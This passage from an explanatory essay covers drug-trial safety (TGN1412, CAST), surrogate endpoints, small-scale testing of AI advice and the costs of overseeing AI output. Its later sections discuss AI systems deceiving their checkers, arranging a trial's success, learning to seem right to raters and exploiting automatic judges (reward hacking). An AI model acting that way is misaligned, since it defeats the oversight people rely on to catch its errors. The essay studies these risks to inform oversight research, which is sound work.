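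Duff's final report made 22 recommendations, according to Day's *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (2006). For trials of this type, the group wanted only one person to get the first dose, with enough time for any reaction to develop before anyone else received it. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the group also suggested that drugs affecting the immune system might be better tested first on patients with the disease than on healthy volunteers, and called for companies and regulators to share information about bad reactions. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* lists access to independent experts among the main proposals, so that a regulator need not rely on its own staff to judge an unfamiliar drug. *Identification of Novel Modalities Through Bibliometric Analysis*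 recounts that regulators later published and then updated a guideline on reducing such risks.

TGN1412 eventually returned to human trials under the name TAB08, as a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. The drug was the same, but the researchers used a better laboratory test, which was less likely to mislead them, and a much lower dose, which reduced the harm the trial could do.

### A measurement that improved while patients died

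Sometimes a test seems safe because it measures something that changes quickly and is easy to see instead of the outcome that matters. Medical researchers call this substitute measure a *surrogate endpoint*. For example, a trial can measure blood pressure instead of strokes, which take years to count.

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which can develop into a fatal rhythm. It was therefore reasonable to expect that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. In a 1983 study, one dose of the drug flecainide suppressed them in all 35 patients with only minor side effects, according to *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy*.

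The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether the patients lived longer. It began in 1987, two years after American regulators approved flecainide for a different rhythm disorder. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the main results. Of 1,498 people who had recently had a heart attack, 755 took flecainide or a similar drug called encainide, and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of ten months because people on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

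*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* points out that the drugs had worked as intended on the extra beats. A doctor who checked the treatment by looking at heart traces would have seen it succeed repeatedly. A second trial, of the drug ethmozine, also ended early, in 1992, because more people were dying.

A doctor would probably not have noticed the deaths either. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 per cent of untreated patients would die during the period. If the drug raises this to 7.5 per cent, a doctor who treats 20 patients can expect 1.5 deaths rather than 0.6, and has a 21 per cent chance of seeing none. If one patient does die, the doctor will probably blame the heart attack. Only a comparison of many similar people, some of whom don't take the drug, can show that the drug is killing patients.

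CAST itself harmed some of the people in it. But doctors might otherwise have gone on giving the drugs to far more patients, so *H* was much smaller than *L*. *H* would have been larger if the researchers had waited until the planned end of the trial to look at the results.

Philosophers often cite this case to argue that trial statistics are better evidence than a plausible mechanism. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, the philosopher Bennett Holman disputes that lesson and sees the case as an example of massive bias from industry sponsorship. Under either reading, the explanation that persuaded people was not enough to justify the treatment. AI systems often give the same kind of explanation, a sensible account of why something ought to work.

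A bad result can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then avoided the drug in patients with other heart conditions, whom CAST had never studied. If some of those patients would have benefited, avoiding the drug was a false rejection.

A month without cracks in the ceiling would be poor evidence that the homeowner's house is safe, just as fewer extra heartbeats were poor evidence of a longer life.

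### Which advice can she try on a small scale?

A partial test is reasonably safe if a small version does only a little harm, warning signs appear early enough for the user to stop, and the user can undo what was done. Trying an AI system's stain remover recipe on a hidden corner of the carpet meets all three conditions, but much advice fails at least one of them.

Making a test smaller does not always make it safer. If an AI system says that a wire is dead, even a brief touch to check could be fatal. Removing a few bricks to test whether a wall is load-bearing can also mislead, because the wall may stay up at first and then collapse when the next brick comes out. Testers also have to know what counts as a small amount, as the TGN1412 trial showed.

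Suppose the AI system says that an old ceiling board contains no asbestos. If the homeowner breaks up the board and still feels well a week later, that is no evidence that the advice was right, because the diseases asbestos causes usually take decades to appear. A laboratory can settle the question by examining a sample, so she doesn't have to test the advice by risking her own health.

Other steps can't be undone. An AI system might advise an injured cyclist to accept an insurer's offer in full and final settlement. The cyclist can't try this out for a month, because signing normally ends the claim, even if the injury later turns out to be much worse.

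Whether a test meets the conditions can depend on what the tester knows. The patient of 1869 went on taking bromide, but never more than about half of his highest dose, and he reduced it at once if he began to confuse his words. He knew that this sign came before anything worse, and he had seen it disappear when he stopped. The man who replaced his salt took a closely related compound but knew none of this, so the same symptoms did not warn him.

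### What a layperson can do alone

A layperson can usually run a partial test when the risk is to something they can copy, hide or replace. If an AI system writes a program to tidy a folder of photographs, the folder's owner can run the program on a copy and compare the two folders. Someone following gardening advice can treat one plant and leave its neighbour untreated. Without the untreated plant, they could mistake the effect of a change in the weather for an effect of the treatment.

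They can also write down beforehand what would make them stop, and ask somebody else to watch for it. A second person is especially useful when the test might affect sleep, mood or judgement. Relying on the same AI system for the list of warning signs without checking it would be unwise, because whatever made the advice wrong may also make the list wrong. For medicines and chemicals, a pharmacist can often say what the signs are, or that no amount is safe to try.

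Some small tests look simple but are beyond a layperson. The homeowner could hire steel props, but she would need to know where the load comes down, how many props it needs and whether the floor beneath can bear it. Somebody who knew these things could probably tell her whether the wall carries load in the first place. She should therefore treat the props as a precaution for a competent builder to use, not as a substitute for one. Nobody should try an unfamiliar substance on their own body because an AI system suggested it.

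Expertise isn't the only reason drug testing needs an institution. A drug company can learn from one volunteer's reaction about a harm that would otherwise reach thousands of patients, so *H* can be a tiny fraction of *L*. The homeowner has only one wall, so the risk of a dangerous test isn't offset by benefits to other houses. But the drug volunteer takes the risk mostly for the benefit of strangers, so the trial needs informed consent, emergency care, somebody independent with the power to stop it, and money to compensate anyone who is hurt. That money has to be available even if the developer goes bankrupt. TeGenero, which developed TGN1412, filed for insolvency four months after the drug's trial.

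Institutions can also collect reports that reveal little on their own. The AI Incident Database, which records harm involving AI systems, lists the bromide case. If ten hospitals each saw one such patient, each might blame an eccentric diet, but someone who read all ten reports could see what the patients had in common and warn the developer.

Developers and outside testers need similar precautions when they test AI systems, because the tests can cause harm. In 2026, some tests harmed organisations that had no part in them. But some plans an AI system might propose could not be tested even in part.

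## How far do checking costs limit what can be overseen?

If checking work usually takes far less effort than producing it, people could oversee AI systems much more capable than themselves. If checking takes about as much effort, people will fall behind as AI systems produce more. Researchers disagree about which is more accurate, partly because they have different kinds of work in mind.

### Why checking often looks easier

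Computer science has the clearest examples of solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a delivery route of less than 500 kilometres that passes 40 shops can take a very long search, but anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route. Problems like this, whose solutions a computer can check quickly, belong to a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that no computer could solve all of them quickly, though nobody has proved it.

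Checking an answer on the web is also often easier than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted how many times AI models used a tool, such as a search engine, to find an answer and to check one. Checking took fewer tool uses in most of the research tasks, and the difference grew as the tasks got harder. Someone looking for a scientist who meets five obscure conditions may have to consider hundreds of people, but they only have to look up one person to check a suggested name.

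Peer review also depends on checking work being easier than doing it, since reviewers spend hours on a paper that took months to write. Christiano holds that this is normal in research and development, and that people can usually recognise good work they couldn't have done themselves. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that studies of language models usually find the same pattern, but cites an exception in which models were better at writing software tests than at telling which tests were correct.

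The difficulty of checking depends partly on the kind of claim. A checker can confirm that a route is shorter than 500 kilometres by adding up the distances, but confirming that no shorter route exists requires ruling out every alternative, which may be as hard as solving the original problem. The advice that the homeowner's wall does nothing to hold up the house is this harder kind of claim, and so is a lawyer's assurance that a contract has no loopholes.

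People also sometimes skip easy checks. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by the computer science conferences NeurIPS and USENIX Security contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Any reviewer could have looked for those references in a few minutes.

### The air conditioner test

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that buyers miss serious flaws even in ordinary goods. His example is the portable air conditioner with one hose. It takes air from the room, heats it and blows it outdoors, so an equal amount of warm air leaks into the house from outside. A model with two hoses avoids this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth thinks that buyers would gladly pay for the second hose if they understood the problem, and that manufacturers don't fix it because buyers don't notice.

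Christiano thought the flaw was smaller. In a comment on johnswentworth's *Preregistration* (2022), he estimated the share of cooling that a one-hose unit loses as

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

He expected a loss of 25 to 30 per cent when cooling a room from 32°C to 27°C. A two-hose unit would then keep the room 33 to 43 per cent further below the outdoor temperature than a one-hose unit would. Wentworth's best guess for this difference was 100 per cent, and he was confident it would be at least 50 per cent.

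He tested this by attaching a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner and hanging thermometers around the room. These are the results from *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*:

| Setting | Room below outdoors, one hose | Room below outdoors, two hoses | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fan | 11.4°C | 12.6°C | 10% |
| High fan | 10.4°C | 12.3°C | 19% |

Both forecasts were far too high. But Wentworth had also measured the room with the air conditioner off, and it was still 7.3°C cooler than outdoors. Either the room warmed up very slowly or cooler neighbouring rooms kept it cool. His measure therefore mostly reflected the effect of the building rather than that of the hoses.

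He then compared the room's temperatures in the tests with the machine on and off. On the high fan setting, one hose had cooled the room by 1.4°C and two hoses by 2.8°C, which matched his guess. Christiano's formula also predicts a large improvement with the temperatures Wentworth measured, because the exhaust was much cooler than Christiano had assumed.

Wentworth warns readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he chose it after seeing the results. It was cooler outdoors during the test with the machine off, and allowing for this by subtracting 7.3°C from each figure in the table instead changes the result. The second hose then improves cooling by about 60 per cent on the high setting and just under 30 per cent on the low one. Which method is better depends on whether the outdoor air or the neighbouring rooms affected the room more, which he didn't measure.

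Buyers may not be making a mistake even if a second hose doubles the cooling. Commenters pointed out that the one-hose air conditioner had cooled the room to about 19°C on a hot day, and that shops also sell two-hose models. Wentworth replied that a hose costs at most $20, while the machine costs $300 to $500. Christiano noted that the official rating already includes a penalty of about 15 per cent for one-hose models, so buyers who compare ratings take part of the flaw into account without having to understand it.

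The experiment can't settle this, because it involved one machine in one room and nobody asked buyers what they knew. It is better evidence of how hard it is to design a check. Wentworth had the machine, about a dozen measurements and a good grasp of the physics, but he chose a measure that mostly missed what he wanted to know. If he hadn't also tested the room with the machine off, he might have concluded that the second hose hardly mattered. Still, the testing took him far less work than designing an air conditioner.

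Wentworth also concludes that if noticing some flaws takes unusual technical knowledge, there are probably others that nobody yet knows enough to notice. He expects these to be the main source of catastrophic risk from AI. This is plausible, but his example is weak evidence for it, because he could explain the flaw in a paragraph.

### Plans that rely on unknown facts

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a stronger argument about checking in points 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), particularly systems that are smarter than people in whatever field they work in.

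Point 28 is that such a system will consider options that people wouldn't think of, so people can't go through all the possibilities themselves. Point 29 is that its output affects a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't tell by inspecting the output whether the consequences will be good. Point 30 is that people would want the system's plans because they couldn't have come up with them themselves. Such a plan must rely on something they don't know, at the very least that its actions lead to the result they want, so what they do know isn't enough to work out everything else the plan would do.

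Yudkowsky illustrates this with an air conditioner too. Someone from the thirteenth century could study a correct design for one and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics that nobody knew at the time.

This is a good argument against relying on foresight, but there are other ways to check. The person from the thirteenth century could turn the machine on and feel the air. Regulators approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do. An AI system could also tell people the fact they were missing and describe an experiment that would confirm it. But Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with plans that would kill everyone if they went wrong, proposed by a system that may be trying to deceive the people checking them. A small trial of such a plan might be impossible, or might succeed only because the system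 arranged it.

One reply is that the overseer doesn't have to ask for such plans. If she knows the system might be wrong or deceptive, she can give it tasks where a bad answer would be easy to spot, and act only when she expects to gain after allowing for the chance she has missed something. The homeowner could ask for a kitchen layout that leaves every wall in place, and check with a tape measure that the table fits.

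The theory of computation gives this reply some support. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that we are unlikely to find a general procedure for certifying that an AI system will behave well in open-ended conditions, because general verification problems quickly become too hard to compute. But it accepts that this doesn't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

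Yudkowsky argues that no plan is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI system. This depends on his view that survival requires a single drastic act. If many modest projects would be enough, such as better security software and better tests for AI systems, people could check them one at a time. Limiting an AI system to tasks that are easy to check also means giving up some benefits, as the homeowner gives up her open kitchen if she leaves every wall in place.

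### How much effort each action gets

An expert with enough time could judge whether almost any single action by an AI system was good, but these systems take far too many actions for anyone to spend that long on each.

Suppose a company's AI systems make a million changes to its software in a year, and its ten reviewers work a total of 16,000 hours. That gives them just under a minute per change. Suppose also that one change contains a security hole that takes an hour to find. The reviewers could easily spend an hour on that change if they knew which one it was. If they instead spend an hour on each of 16,000 changes chosen at random, they have a 1.6 per cent chance of examining it.

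Whether people can oversee an AI system depends on how much effort they can put into checking each action, as well as on how capable the system is. Effort is likely to matter most for systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. If a whole company spent a year examining one suspicious change made by such a system, it would probably understand the change. Even that much effort might not be enough for a far more capable system.

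The budget also has to allow for delay. If a software agent must wait a day for approval before each step, its users will be tempted to let it act without approval.

On this view, research on scalable oversight is useful if it lets reviewers find more errors per hour, even if it never lets them judge work they couldn't judge before. In Lijo's model, a tool that halved the average time needed to find an error would cut the share of drafts with a missed error from about 0.85 per cent to 0.42 per cent.

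Reviewers who have less time per item tend to be more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to the company's code that somebody normally reviews.

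By the tenth month, the company was nearing its goal and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated tools soon reviewed more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that the company had to undo or repair did not rise.

That last result is reassuring. It may mean that the automated reviewers worked well, or that the earlier human comments had prevented few serious faults. But a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the figures don't include faults that nobody has found. The results also come from a single firm with generous access to AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them.

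### An economy that cannot afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the idea of a checking budget to the whole economy. In their model, every task has two costs:

cost of automating = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost of checking = expert's pay × time until the result is known / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of checking it. Experience makes checking faster, but more experienced experts charge more. If an expert with twice the experience takes half the time but charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more. Checking is also expensive when results take a long time to appear, because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until then.

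Firms automate a task when the AI system costs less than a worker. People can afford to check it when the check costs less than the most anyone would pay for one. This gives four kinds of task, which Catalini and colleagues call zones:

| | People can afford to check | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a worker | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| AI is not cheaper | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

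Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top but not from the right column to the left, so more and more of them end up in the Runaway Risk Zone. Firms use AI for those tasks anyway, because they keep the profit while other people bear much of the risk. Similarly, the homeowner's insurer bore part of the risk when she skipped the engineer.

Catalini and colleagues think the early success of chatbots and image generators fits this account, because users can judge a picture or a short reply in seconds. They also expect a shortage of people who can check AI output. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so firms that automate that work may train fewer of the experts they will need later.

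The model plausibly explains why firms would use AI systems they can't supervise, but several of its assumptions exaggerate the problem. One is that unchecked work has no value. The homeowner could benefit on average from trusting a reliable enough adviser without checking. The assumption is more reasonable where one error could wipe out the gains from thousands of good answers.

The model also makes it partly true by definition that checking depends on people. Once somebody turns a check into something a computer can measure, such as a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as automated work rather than checking. The checking that remains must then be work that only people can do. The important question is how much of it remains, which we can't learn from a definition.

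There is some reason to expect the gap between producing work and checking it to shrink slowly. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that better AI won't close this gap in science. A better system lets one person produce many more plausible papers, but somebody still has to apply any improvement in checking to each paper separately. This is true of human judgement but much less true of a program that can look up the references in 10,000 papers overnight.

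The formula for checking costs has no term for tools, although Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in them. It also treats each task as either checked or not. But a firm that audits a random twentieth of an AI system's routine work pays about a twentieth of the cost of checking it all, and still learns roughly how often the system is wrong. Random audits offer little protection, however, against a single disastrous action.

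Catalini and colleagues' model may understate the danger in one respect. They measure the gap by subtracting the share of tasks that people can afford to check from the share that AI can do cheaply. If both shares are 60 per cent, the gap is zero, even though the two shares may cover different tasks. The overlap could be as small as 20 per cent of all tasks, in which case firms could automate another 40 per cent that nobody can afford to check.

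### How much review AI work needs

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tried to measure how much of an AI system's output a person has to review to leave errors in no more than 1 per cent of items, if they start with the answers the model is least sure of. Four AI models did six kinds of document work common in financial firms, such as extracting a fund's terms or checking whether an account balance agrees with its transactions.

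| What the AI system did | Share needing review | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 100% | 20 of 20 cases |
| Cited sources and stated its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 cases |
| Also checked its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 cases |

Ahuja used half of the documents to decide how confident an answer had to be before a reviewer could skip it, then tested that rule on the other half. This is a fair test, because a firm would also have to set its rule before seeing new work. When the system also checked its own work, it took 2.3 times as long as doing the task alone, and the extra saving in review was small.

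The 100 per cent figure is less informative than it looks because it follows from the method. A reviewer who can use only the system's stated confidence has no basis for deciding what to check when the system states none. In practice, a firm would notice that the models made no mistakes in extracting fund terms, and would check that work less than the account balances, which the models got right about 80 per cent of the time.

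The 49 per cent figure is also limited because it comes from one independent researcher's work on six tasks, four of which used artificial documents that were tidier than real ones. When the models summarised real company filings, their confidence was almost useless for telling right claims from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence therefore reduces the amount of review needed only where tests have shown that it helps tell right claims from wrong ones.

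Even the answer key put one client in the wrong legal category, so two models lost marks for correct answers and a third got full marks for making the same mistake. The automatic checks on the data all missed the error. Ahuja found it only by looking into a result that seemed implausible.

Reducing the share of cases that need review may not be enough if the number of cases grows faster. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a hypothetical agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. Suppose it used to approve 20 harmful products among 1,000 applications. It now approves 30 among 3,000. It presumably also approves about three times as many good products, so whether the public is worse off depends on how much harm a bad one does.

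The paper mainly argues that a one-off increase in staff only delays overload if the work of reviewing keeps growing. If that work grows by 30 per cent a year, an agency that doubles its staff once delays the point at which it is overwhelmed by only 2.6 years. To keep up permanently, it would have to increase its capacity by 30 per cent every year or limit how much people can submit. The paper doesn't estimate these rates from any agency's records, but it cites signs of growth. Applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI, though one month could be exceptional. The argument doesn't apply where a computer can do the checking, or where the institution controls how much work comes in, as a hospital largely does when its own doctors use AI to read scans.

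### When developers reward what they cannot check

How much checking people can do also affects what AI systems learn, because training on people's ratings rewards a model for seeming right when the raters can't tell whether it is.

This can happen even when raters judge well on average. Suppose they approve 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, but 95 per cent of wrong answers that sound confident and cite a plausible source. If such answers are rare at first, the raters look reliable. But training makes the most approved answers more common, so these answers can spread until the raters' average record is a poor guide to how well they judge the system's answers. Yudkowsky similarly argues in his essay that people's errors follow regular patterns, so a system that learns to predict their ratings accurately will learn the errors too.

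Random mistakes by raters do less damage than mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated choosing the best of 4,096 answers with a judge whose scores had a correlation of only 0.5 with real quality. This still achieved about half the improvement that a perfect judge would have. The same paper describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained models against an automatic judge that imitated a better one. The automatic judge's scores kept rising, while the better judge's scores rose at first and then fell.

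In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were right, but not better at the tasks themselves. Human judges with limited time accepted more wrong answers as a result. Newer models might make the problem worse. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that training models to avoid obvious errors, follow formatting conventions and cite sources makes their work harder to distinguish from careful human work by surface checks. A rater who used to spot bad answers by their sloppy references then loses that clue, even if the reasoning is no better.

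Later results suggest that the effect depends on the training method. Of the two debate-training experiments described earlier, one reduced reward hacking and the other taught models to exploit their judge. Both used AI judges, so neither shows how well debate training would work with human judges who can't check the answers.

Mistakes can also build up when developers train a model on its own approved results. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a cycle in which a model proposes results, a checker accepts some of them, and the accepted ones become training data for the next version. Suppose the model proposes 10,000 results in each round, of which 8,000 are wrong, and the checker accepts 90 per cent of the correct results and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. (These figures are also assumptions.) If 1,000 of the correct results are new, the checker adds 900 new correct results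 and 80 errors to the training data. Later, when the model has found most of the easy results, perhaps only 50 are new. The checker then adds 45 new correct results and 80 errors, although its accuracy has not changed.

A checker good enough for easy discoveries can therefore be too weak for hard ones. To add more truths than errors in the later round, the checker would have to accept fewer than 0.56 per cent of wrong results. Proof assistants can meet this standard in mathematics, but hardly any human reviewer could meet it in medicine or policy. Mixing the original training data back in can stop the model from concentrating on its early results, according to Avestimehr and colleagues, but it doesn't remove errors the checker has already accepted.

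Developers can avoid part of the problem by training models mainly on tasks that a computer can check. Models are then likely to improve faster at mathematics and programming than at advice about walls or pensions, and a user impressed by the mathematics may trust the advice too much.

Developers could also pay for fewer, better ratings. If larger models need fewer examples to learn from, a developer might replace 1,000 one-minute ratings with 33 half-hour ones, which take about the same total time. This would help most if the raters were experts. Recchia's participants were no more accurate than the model after researching for about that long, so giving untrained raters half an hour might just make them more confident in their mistakes.
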